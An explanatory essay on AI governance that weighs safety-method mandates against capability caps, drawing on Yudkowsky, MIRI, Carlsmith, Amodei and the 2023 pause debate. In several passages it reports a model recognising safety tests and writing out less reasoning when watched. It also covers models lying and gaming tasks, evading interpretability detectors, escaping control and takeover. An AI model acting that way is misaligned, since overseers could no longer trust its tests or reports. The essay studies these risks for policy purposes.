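# Why the insufficiency of known alignment methods leads some to favour limits on AI capability over required safety methods

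## Rules about methods and limits on capability

Governments that want advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to be safer can regulate how developers work, how safe systems must be, or how capable systems may become. Some researchers and campaigners favour limits on capability because they think nobody yet knows how to keep a sufficiently capable system under human control. They argue that even a law requiring every developer to take every known precaution would leave most of the danger in place.

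### Alignment, frontier models and compute

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims that its developers and users intend. It is hard partly because developers train a modern model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. They adjust a neural network, a very large set of numbers, until it does well on some measure, and it may do well for a bad reason. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, mention models that solve a task by relying on irrelevant details, such as timestamps, that happen to go with the right answer. An error like that makes a tool that reads medical scans less accurate, but it could lead a system that plans and acts for days at a time to work towards something nobody asked for. The worry is greatest about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, because people might be unable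 to check what it does or stop it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. That definition is too imprecise for a law, so California's SB 53, a 2025 act, uses a numerical threshold. According to *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, the act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other changes to the model. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to an estimate from the International AI Safety Report 2026 cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

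Legislators count operations because they are the easiest thing to count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute, the processing power used to build or run AI, is easier to regulate than the other two technical inputs, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, but chips are physical objects, and a supplier can refuse to sell them to a given buyer. A large training run is hard to hide because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Developers can measure and report the amount of computation, and others can verify it. A small number of firms also dominate several key steps in making the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the same case but adds that current policy instruments assume, without demonstrating, that hardware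 controls are technically feasible.

A limit on training compute caps an input as a proxy for limiting capability. Regulators have used inputs this way before, for example by calculating a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns instead of measuring them at the chimney. Compute predicts capability much more loosely. Better algorithms yield more capability from the same number of operations, and Sastry and colleagues also warn of narrow models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) contains a similar finding, that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

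A limit on compute must also specify which operations count. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) discusses counting all the compute used to develop and deploy a model, whereas the EU's AI Act seems to count only pretraining, the first long stage of training. The broader count would be more intrusive because officials would have to learn something about what the chips were doing.

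### Three kinds of rule

Road safety has an example of each kind of rule that matters in this debate.

| Kind of rule | What it does | On the road | For AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method mandate | Requires developers to use named safety practices | Every car must have headlights and seat belts | Developers must test models for dangerous abilities and publish a risk plan |
| Outcome rule | Names a level of safety to show and leaves the method to the developer | A new car must reach a set score in a crash test | A developer must show that the chance of losing control of a model is below a set figure |
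| Capability cap | Forbids building or running AI above a stated level of ability, whatever the safety methods | Nobody may drive faster than 30 km/h on this street, however good the car | Nobody may build a system that can design its own successor without human help |

A rule that requires a method can be nearly equivalent to one that requires an outcome. A Mercatus Center paper quotes the court in *Wood v. General Motors* (1988), which said that requiring that a driver be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring that the car have lights. The two rules are similar in that case because everybody knows how to light a road. They differ greatly when nobody knows what equipment would achieve the outcome, and much of the dispute over AI depends on that difference.

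Scholars of regulation sort rules slightly differently. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and matches a type of rule to each stage. Technology-based rules, which many writers call prescriptive, specify what the firm must do. Performance-based rules specify the result it must achieve, such as keeping workers' exposure to a chemical below a ceiling. Management-based rules require the firm to draw up its own plan for finding and controlling hazards. Prescriptive and management-based rules both count as method mandates in the table above, because a firm complies by taking the required steps, whatever the result. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) describes the same division as one between means and ends.

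Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best type of rule depends on how similar firms are and whether government can measure results at a reasonable cost. If firms run similar operations with stable technology, officials can find one good method and require every firm to use it. If officials can measure results, a performance rule will usually cost less, since each firm looks for its own cheapest way to comply. Management-based rules are most justified where firms differ and results are hard to measure.

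Food safety is one of their cases. Inspectors who looked at and smelled carcasses had little chance of detecting microbes, so in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at every stage of processing, set a limit at each critical point, and keep records. US chemical plants came under similar duties in 1992, after a 1984 accident at Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Planning duties can also be weak. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to write a plan for using less of them but doesn't require them to follow it.

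General-purpose AI looks like another case for management-based rules, as Coglianese and Crum argue. Models vary too much, and change too quickly, for officials to prescribe how to build them. Performance standards may suit a narrow use, but a standard for taking restaurant orders is no longer enough if the ordering system starts answering questions about life-threatening allergies. Developers, given the right incentives, are better placed than officials to find such problems. Coglianese and Crum also think an outright ban on foundation models (the large, general models on which other products run) would be undesirable, just as it would be undesirable to ban knives because some danger remains after sensible precautions.

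This is good advice for the problems they describe, which mostly depend on who uses a model and for what. But it assumes, as Coglianese and Lazer state openly, that a firm can generally work out how to reach the social goal more easily than government can. A meat processor knows its own production line, and food scientists know what kills bacteria. If developers know no better than officials how to keep a very capable system under control, requiring them to plan won't draw out any private expertise. Experience may not provide the missing knowledge either. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* notes that the effect of safety rules is inherently difficult to assess when they are meant to prevent catastrophes that are already rare.

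With all of these types, the regulator tries to make an activity safe but largely lets the firm decide how powerful it is. A speed limit restrains the activity itself. The clearest account of why one might do this comes from Vision Zero, the road safety policy that Sweden's parliament adopted in 1997. Its aim is that eventually nobody dies or is seriously injured on the roads. Tingvall and Haworth (1999), in *Vision Zero*, listed the highest travel speeds compatible with that aim: 30 km/h where cars may hit pedestrians, 50 where cars may hit each other side-on, 70 where they may collide head-on, and 100 or more where neither side-on nor head-on collisions are possible. They assumed best practice in vehicle design and seat belts on every occupant, so the limits deal with the harm that remains after everyone has adopted the known protections.

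The comparison with AI has a weak spot. Road engineers know well how injury rises with speed, and speed is a single number. Nobody has a comparable curve for AI, whose abilities are many and uneven, so whoever sets a capability cap has to rely much more on judgement. (The phrase "speed limit" also turns up in this debate with another meaning. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, uses it for a ceiling on training compute that rises slowly over time, which is a limit on the pace of development.)

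### The adoption gap and the knowledge gap

The speeds in Vision Zero illustrate the difference between two sources of danger that are easy to confuse. Some people die because they did not wear a seat belt, while others die wearing one in the best car on the market because the crash was too violent for any belt. In AI, the adoption gap is the risk that remains because developers do not use existing safety methods. The knowledge gap is the risk that remains even when developers use every known method, because none is good enough.

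Both appear in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries prepared in Singapore. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Their clearest example is child safety. Filters can remove abuse material from training data, and classifiers and watermarks can help to detect it later. The main barriers to these detection tools are standardisation and adoption. Existing methods are not fully sufficient even here, because people can strip the safeguards out of openly released models, and protection that survives such tampering is still a research problem.

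Safety testing illustrates the knowledge gap. A developer learns whether a model is dangerous largely by watching what it does in tests, but a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it, for instance by understating its harmful abilities. Casper and colleagues list evaluations that still work under these conditions among the research priorities. Rodriguez reports that in safety tests of OpenAI's model Astra in 2026, the model could tell around half the time that it was in a test, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. A developer could run every existing test and still not know whether a model is dangerous, so more testing of the same sort does not solve the problem.

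Suppose, for illustration, that AI development in its present form carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that this would fall to 7 per cent if every developer used every known method. The adoption gap is then three percentage points and the knowledge gap seven. Even a perfectly enforced method mandate could not reduce the risk below 7 per cent, because legislators can only require practices that someone has already invented. If known methods would instead reduce the risk to 3 per cent, the same mandate would remove most of the danger. Nobody has measured these gaps for AI, and disagreements about mandates and caps are often about their relative size.

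A mandate may still narrow the knowledge gap indirectly, over time. Coglianese and Lazer expect management-based rules to push firms to look for solutions they would not otherwise have sought, and a law could require spending on alignment research. But requiring a search does not guarantee that anyone will find the answer, or find it before developers build the systems that need it. Rigid prescriptive rules may even discourage the search, since a firm that has to install a particular technology has less reason to look for a better one.

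### When an outcome rule acts as a cap

An outcome rule sets a required level of safety without specifying a method, and lets a developer build any system that it can show to be safe enough. If nobody can yet show this for systems above a certain level of capability, developers cannot lawfully build them. The rule then works as a capability cap, even if its text mentions no level of capability.

Vision Zero's speed limits are derived from a required outcome, that no foreseeable crash should be more violent than the human body can tolerate without lasting harm. A pedestrian can't tolerate being hit by even a well-designed car travelling at more than about 30 km/h, so the limit is 30 where people cross among the traffic. Towns that want faster traffic can separate the crossings from the road, which raises the permissible speed.

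Rodriguez describes a scheme for AI with the same structure and compares it to making a builder prove that a skyscraper is sound before adding floors. Once a model became dangerously capable, its developer would have to prove that it could control the model before making the model more powerful. A developer with good evidence of control would lose hardly any time, but one without it might have to stop for years.

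Whether an outcome rule has this effect depends on who bears the burden of proof. By Rodriguez's account, the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. A rule that requires the developer to prove safety would block a release in that situation, while a rule that requires an official to prove danger would allow it. The standard of evidence matters just as much. An official who accepts good behaviour in tests that the model can recognise will pass systems that nobody has shown to be safe, and the rule will no longer cap capability.

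An outcome rule that no developer can yet meet stops blocking a developer who produces the required evidence, whereas a fixed cap stays until someone with authority changes it. But a check on a finished model comes after the model exists, when thieves could steal it or, if it is capable enough, it might try to escape. A limit on training compute can apply before training starts, though compute is only a rough measure of ability.

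If the main problem is that developers don't use known safety methods, the obvious remedy is to require them, and the literature on regulation contains plenty of guidance on how to write such requirements. It is harder to decide which kind of rule fits if the main problem is that the known methods are insufficient.

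## The argument from insufficient methods to a limit on capability

The belief that no known method would keep a superhuman AI under control is only part of the argument for limiting capability. A person can hold that belief and still think it hopeless to limit what people build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of a ban, held roughly that position in 2022. By the following spring he was calling for a worldwide halt, although his view of alignment had hardly changed.

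### From *AGI Ruin* to a worldwide halt

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which he wrote in June 2022, is a long list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. Yudkowsky set a low bar for success. He would have accepted a powerful system with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, without proof that it was safe or an exact match to human values, but he thought nobody was on course to build even that.

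His main reason is that developers have to train a system where its mistakes are harmless and then use it where they are not. The good behaviour they instil has to survive that change, and some problems may appear only afterwards. A weak system gains little by deceiving its makers, but a strong one that behaves well only because people are watching looks the same from outside as a safe one.

Yudkowsky also doubted that tools for looking inside models would be enough. A developer who trains a model against a detector of bad thoughts is partly training it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. If the developer discovers that a model is planning to kill people, they still won't know how to build an equally strong model that isn't. Legally required tests and audits might therefore persuade one company to shelve a dangerous model, but the next company would still have no better way to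 build a safe one.

He thought the problem could be solved. He guessed that researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But they lack the time to work out what would be in it, and they can't try again after a failure that kills everyone.

Although that sounds like a case for buying time, *AGI Ruin* also says that humanity can't simply decide not to build AGI, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky expected that within two years of the first group becoming able to destroy the world, five more would be able to as well. If the powerful groups all held back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He thought a "pivotal" act was necessary instead, in which whoever built AGI first used it to prevent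 everyone else from building a dangerous one. But that would take an aligned AGI, which he didn't expect anyone to have.

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called for a complete stop after all. An open letter had just proposed a six-month pause, and he replied in TIME magazine that six months was far too short (*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, 2023). Getting from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than 60 years, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe, even in the minimal sense that it doesn't kill everyone, could well take half that long. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs and a ceiling on the computing power used in any run. The ceiling would fall over the years to offset better algorithms, which partly meets his own objection of 2022. He also saw some hope, because friends had told him that people outside the industry,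 on hearing about the risk of extinction, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build AGI.

If every known method falls far short, it hardly matters which company uses more of them. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* reports that Yudkowsky told the New York Times that OpenAI's management was worse than most and some of Anthropic's staff were better than most. But he said that "none of this makes a difference" and that the law should treat all the companies alike. In the terms used earlier, he thinks the adoption gap is trivial compared with the knowledge gap.

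In November 2025, MIRI's governance researchers made a more moderate case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, since industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They discuss several alternatives, including government licensing, a single global AI project, and racing ahead while slowing down opponents. They object that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". Without that knowledge, a licensing office couldn't usefully assess applicants. They therefore propose that the United States and China lead an agreement to stop work towards superintelligence while the alignment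 problem remains unsolved.

They concede that a ban is usually a poor way to deal with a dangerous technology, but make an exception for superintelligence because they think it uniquely dangerous. They also say they won't fully defend the claim that developers are failing to solve alignment in time, and regard it as enough to give reasons to think that success is far from guaranteed. Their argument therefore requires much less than Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom, but it works only if readers agree that a risk of around 10 per cent justifies a halt.

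### Building the brakes first

In March 2026, in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith reached a milder conclusion than MIRI's. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself. He says a society needs three things to develop AI safely: safety progress, or getting better at making AI safe; risk evaluation, or finding out how dangerous a given step would be; and capability restraint, or the ability to hold development back when safety requires it.

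Carlsmith's basic case for restraint is that safety progress takes time. If developers at each stage have too little time to make sure the next stage won't destroy humanity, they will fail. AI systems can take over much of the research and speed it up, but the time available still matters. Carlsmith thinks many opponents of restraint haven't faced this. In his view, anyone who admits that survival might depend on slowing down, but still rules it out, is in effect saying that in the cases where it does, "our plan is to die".

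His first priority is the option to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes". People who disagree about how well present methods work can agree on that, because even those who expect the methods to work can want the option in case they don't. Work on it has to start early because governments need time to find and monitor the world's AI chips, and Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring will become harder as the hardware spreads and more firms learn to make it.

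Carlsmith would have restraint apply again at each new level of capability, with a realistic way for developers to earn permission to continue, rather than as one long pause followed by a return to the race. He rejects the view that people should largely give up technical alignment research and campaign for a ban, a position he finds close to that of Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. His greatest worry about restraint is that a body strong enough to stop AI development around the world might concentrate power dangerously.

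### The premises

These writers differ in tone and confidence, but an argument for a capability cap over a method mandate needs roughly the following.

1. Even if every developer used every known method, AI at a superhuman level would carry a high risk of catastrophe.
2. Nobody could undo the catastrophe, so developers could not learn from it and try again.
3. Governments can, in practice, keep AI below the dangerous level.
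4. People will use the time gained to find better methods.

In 2022, Yudkowsky accepted the first two and denied the third. Carlsmith accepts weaker forms of all of them, but has real doubts about how long any limit would last.

### How far the known methods fall short

Scher and colleagues point to failures on problems that ought to be much easier than controlling a superintelligence. Users can still "jailbreak" frontier models by wording requests to get output that developers tried to prevent. Despite their developers' efforts, models also lie to users and find ways to score well on a task without doing what anyone wanted. OpenAI's Astra is a more worrying case. It often recognised tests, and it wrote out less of its reasoning, or chain of thought, when it detected that it was being read. Developers often check a model by reading this reasoning. The Astra results are good evidence that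 evaluation is weak, but only indirect evidence that a more capable system would try to do harm.

There is also evidence that methods are improving. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers, AI systems working on alignment, had mitigated ten failures chosen as targets. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, holds that lessons from current models carry over to more capable ones. If he is right, each generation gives developers practice for the next, and the jump that worries Yudkowsky becomes a series of small steps. Success on chosen targets can't settle this, because *AGI Ruin* is mostly concerned with failures that nobody has yet seen, which therefore could not be targets. But Yudkowsky's prediction is hard to test safely. If the worst problems appear only in systems powerful enough to kill everyone, no result from a weaker system could show that he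 is wrong, and people who don't already share his expectation have no decisive reason to adopt it.

Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on the choices of those who build it and the societies that govern it, rather than being fixed. He believes the right choices can make the risk "very small". His examples include how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

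Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied on 2 December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He calls Amodei's view the operational excellence theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. He agrees that careless developers can make things worse and that safeguards deal with most of the problems of today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. But he regards even Anthropic's standard as "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so he thinks it would not help enough if every other company copied it.

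Amodei and Mowshowitz are partly talking about different things. One of Amodei's right choices is to hold a model back, and a developer may have to do that because no known method makes the model safe. His "very small" is also a claim about what is achievable, whereas his forecast, as reported by Scher and colleagues, was a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Somebody could hold both views. Amodei's essay doesn't give evidence that present methods, used well, would be sufficient at a superhuman level. Mowshowitz has no proof that they wouldn't be, since his evidence, like everyone's, covers today's systems.

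### A catastrophe that nobody can undo

Engineers usually make dangerous technology safer by studying accidents. *AGI Ruin* argues that most of the danger from AGI comes from not being able to do this, because developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. Yudkowsky agrees that they can gather plenty of information from weaker systems beforehand, but he doubts that it will be the right information.

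Scher and colleagues think that humanity could probably survive some harms from AI, such as mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism or a war that AI helped to start, terrible as these would be. They use "irreversible" mainly for systems that permanently take power from people. For the survivable harms, a government could start by requiring certain safety methods and tighten the requirements after the first accidents. The case for acting before any accident depends on the possibility of a takeover.

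Smaller failures could come first, in which a system tries to escape human control and people stop it. These would weaken the point about a single try if developers learned something from them that applied to stronger systems. Permanence can also be a reason against delay, because an authoritarian government might use AI to secure lasting dominance while more cautious countries hold back. Carlsmith takes this danger seriously and thinks advocates of restraint have been too ready to dismiss it.

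### Whether a limit could hold

A limit would probably start with computing power, which is easier to control than algorithms. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developers stopped, a rogue group with a tenth of their compute would need a tenfold gain in efficiency, or about 3.3 halvings, to catch up. That would take a little over two years. A group with a hundredth of their compute would need twice as many halvings, which would take about four and a half years.

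These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues put the halving time between 5 and 14 months, which gives a range of about 17 months to nearly four years for the group with a tenth of the compute. A pause might slow algorithmic improvement, because researchers use a great deal of compute to test new algorithms, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of maintaining a limit for at least a few years by controlling compute, but that it would struggle to do so for decades. Monitoring algorithmic research everywhere would require surveillance that he finds frightening in its own right.

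Countries also have to want a limit, and Carlsmith uses a simple example to show that two rivals might. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Getting there first lowers the risk if your rival is rushing, but if your rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, and winning may not be worth that. If it isn't, each side does best by matching the other, so a shared decision to go slowly can be stable if both expect it. Many people assume instead that countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The shared decision fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because that government will rush whatever the other does.

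### A leaky cap and a perfect mandate

A limit on capability can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. How often it can fail and still be worthwhile depends on how good the known alignment methods are, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose, for illustration, that superhuman AI carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe if only some developers are careful, as is the case today, and a 30 per cent risk if every developer uses every known method. Suppose also that AI at today's level carries a 2 per cent risk.

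A perfectly enforced method mandate leaves a risk of 30 per cent. A cap leaves 2 per cent if it holds. Let *q* be the probability that it fails, and suppose that failure means a careless builder reaches the superhuman level, with a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe. The risk under the cap is then

0.02 × (1 − *q*) + 0.50 × *q* = 0.02 + 0.48*q*.

This is below 0.30 as long as *q* is below 0.28 ÷ 0.48, or about 58 per cent. A cap that is more likely to fail than to hold can therefore carry less risk than a flawless mandate. But if *q* is above about 79 per cent, the risk is higher than the 40 per cent under today's practice, because the cap restrains the careful builders while a careless one goes ahead.

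If the known methods were much better, and using all of them would reduce the risk at superhuman level to 5 per cent, the cap would be the safer choice only if *q* were below 0.03 ÷ 0.48, or about 6 per cent. Few laws are that reliable. Two people who agree about how well a cap would work can therefore disagree about whether to have one, because one of them trusts present alignment methods more.

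The comparison favours the mandate by assuming that every builder complies with it. If the builder who evades a cap would evade a mandate too, the mandate leaves a risk of 0.30 + 0.20*q*, and the cap leaves less at any *q* below 100 per cent. In practice, the two would probably be evaded at different rates, because a company has much more reason to evade a law that forbids its next product than one that makes it run more tests.

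The same numbers help to explain why Carlsmith wants brakes before anyone decides whether to use them. Suppose the known methods are equally likely to leave a risk of 30 per cent or 5 per cent, and a cap would fail one time in five. If a government must choose without knowing how good the methods are, the average risk is 17.5 per cent under the mandate and 11.6 per cent under the cap. If it can find out first and then pick the better policy, the average falls to 8.3 per cent, provided the evidence is sound and arrives in time.

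The example leaves out the harm that enforcing a limit could do. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* says that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. One commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum post about the article thought this made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put the chance of doom above 99 per cent, but was "absolutely insane" for those who put it below 20 per cent. The larger the risk that remains after every known precaution, the more a government can reasonably sacrifice to avoid it.

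### What the extra time has to achieve

The value of a temporary cap depends partly on what happens after officials lift it. If the cap holds perfectly but officials lift it when methods are no better than before, the total risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.30, or about 31 per cent. The cap has then only delayed the risk, and the total is slightly worse than under the mandate alone.

Let *r* be the risk from AI at superhuman level on the day officials lift the cap, assuming every alignment method known by then is in use. The table shows how low *r* must be for the cap to have been worth imposing, given the chance that the cap fails before that day.

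| Chance that the cap fails | Risk while the cap is in force | Value of *r* at which the cap only equals the mandate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2% | 28.6% |
| 20% | 11.6% | 23.5% |
| 40% | 21.2% | 15.0% |
| About 58% | 30% | 0% |

If a cap on capability is dependable, almost any progress in alignment is enough to justify it. A cap that fails two times in five is worth imposing only if researchers meanwhile halve the risk that known methods would leave. An advocate who expects weak enforcement therefore has to expect substantial progress in alignment research.

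Yudkowsky thought in 2023 that alignment research might need 30 years or more, while Carlsmith thinks a limit on AI capability might hold for a few. If both are right, the limit would end long before the research is done. Yudkowsky and Soares hope to use the time to raise human intelligence, so that smarter people can solve alignment, but Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade. He puts more faith in AI systems that do alignment research themselves, since human researchers are scarce and slow. However, this would require fairly capable models and a lot of compute, which a strict cap would withhold.

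Delay also does harm, because people go on dying of causes that safe superintelligence might prevent. Carlsmith cites a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that considers only the interests of people now alive. On that view, even if the risk starts at 99 per cent, its starting level matters less than how quickly it falls, and a delay of more than a few years is rarely worthwhile. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. Continued delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, which he thinks is quite easy for at least several years.

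A policy could pass this test and still leave the risk high. If the risk started at 30 per cent and fell by one point a year, a five-year limit would be worth having by Carlsmith's test, but the risk at the end would still be 25 per cent.

Amodei also thinks that safety work is short of time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls for companies to improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up, though he disagrees with MIRI about stopping altogether.

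### Other conclusions from the same premise

Someone convinced that known methods are insufficient might want to fund better ones instead. Yudkowsky is scathing about this idea in *AGI Ruin*. He thought a billion dollars would mostly produce noise, because the field had no way to tell real progress from work that merely looked successful. His objection applies to the alignment research of 2022 and would be weaker against a field that had learned to test its results. It also weakens the case for a cap, because if researchers can't recognise a solution, ten more years won't help them much more than another billion dollars would. Carlsmith thinks technical work is worth doing with or without a limit. The example above supports this, since research lowers both the risk that would remain under a mandate and the risk on the day a cap ends.

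An outcome rule is also consistent with the premise. Carlsmith would make it illegal for a company to take a step that might kill everyone unless a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards, on the basis of a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. MIRI's remark about regulators is only a partial objection to this, because officials who don't know how to align an AI can still see that a company has failed to show that it knows how, and refuse permission. It is harder to decide what evidence should satisfy them. Carlsmith warns against demanding a formal proof or near-total consensus, because the world remains exposed to other dangers while it waits. However, a lower standard might approve an unsafe model that has only learned to pass the safety tests.

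The remaining response is resignation, since a person who expects every method and limit to fail may see little point in campaigning for either. Parts of *AGI Ruin* read that way. Yudkowsky wrote that tools that reveal what a model is thinking would merely let people die "with more dignity" if one company held back and another went ahead. His article in TIME the following year shows how much this outlook depended on a political judgement. Once he thought the public might support a halt, he asked for one, although he had no better alignment method to offer.

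## The 2023 pause proposals and the first objections

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, asked AI developers to stop training their largest models for six months. Yudkowsky responded later that month by calling for a much broader, worldwide halt.

### Six months to write the rules

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, less than a month earlier. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. Under the proposal, developers could keep selling and improving their existing models.

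Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. By early May there were 27,565.

The letter did not explain how to tell whether a model was more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using training compute as a proxy and pausing runs above some threshold, which would be a temporary input cap.

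The letter proposed safety methods as well as a pause. Labs and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and independent experts would audit compliance. The protocols had to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

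A short pause suits this plan if the main problem is competition. The Future of Life Institute believed that the labs would like to pause but felt pressure to keep up with one another, and a joint stop would relieve that pressure while they agreed on precautions. But if nobody knows which precautions would work, six months of drafting would produce either a weak protocol or one that no developer could meet, and enforcing the second would turn the pause into an indefinite cap. The institute conceded that the work would take longer than six months and hoped that the pause would at least channel political will. Yudkowsky thought that the missing knowledge might take decades to find, so he wanted a halt with no end date.

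No pause took place, and developers went on to train larger models.

### What researchers can learn from weaker models

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, held a week-long debate on whether to pause AI. Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained models) at the research group EleutherAI, made the most detailed case against a pause, arguing that it would confine alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, cause a sudden jump in capability when it ended, and drive AI work underground or into countries with looser rules.

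Belrose argued that alignment research depends on trial and error, which a pause would limit. Engineers almost never get a complex system right the first time, so they need to watch it misbehave, correct it and try again. She thought GPT-4 was already fairly well aligned, so researchers had little left to learn from it. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, and in her view they produced theory that was mostly useless and sometimes misleading. She expected a pause to bring those conditions back.

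The simplest reply to the objection that a pause would slow alignment research is that slower research does less harm if AI systems aren't getting stronger. Several participants added that researchers still had far more to learn from existing models, since much interpretability work was still on systems about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

Belrose was also optimistic because developers can read and change every number in a neural network, whereas parents can't do that with a child's brain, and most children still turn out reasonably well. She expected training to remove a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan doesn't help a model get good ratings. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that a trained network is like a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. Anyone can look at the numbers, but it may take months to work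 out what a few of them do. Belrose answered that developers don't need to understand a network to correct it, because training pushes it with little effort towards whatever behaviour they reward. They therefore disagree mainly about whether behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations, which is also what worries Yudkowsky.

Evidence since then partly supports both sides. Developers have learned things from stronger models that they could hardly have learned from GPT-4. OpenAI's Astra could often tell that it was in a safety test, and Anthropic's automated researchers could only work on alignment because they were capable enough to do research. These examples support Belrose's argument about the value of access. Her claim that alignment was keeping pace has held up less well. After three more years of work on frontier models, the Singapore Consensus still lists as a research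 priority tests that work even when the model recognises them. The objection also weakens as models improve, because a pause that started in 2026 would leave researchers with far more capable systems to study than GPT-4.

### How a pause builds up an overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of better or more plentiful chips that builds up while a rule keeps developers from using them for larger training runs. Belrose pointed out that most pause proposals, including the Future of Life Institute's, would not stop research on chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation a dollar could buy on graphics processors, the chips most often used for AI, doubled about every two and a half years.

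Suppose that a developer spends $100 million on one large training run each year, and that the first run uses one unit of compute. Chips keep improving, so the same money buys about 1.32 times as much compute each year. Suppose also that a government caps each training run at one unit for five years and then lifts the cap all at once.

| Year | Largest run without a pause | Largest run with a pause |
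| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The run in year 5 is the same size with or without the pause. But the pause takes people from one unit to four in a single step, when they would otherwise have seen four models of intermediate size and could have noticed a problem while it was small. Belrose thought that almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from jumps like this, because people would have little time to see what a new system was doing and correct it.

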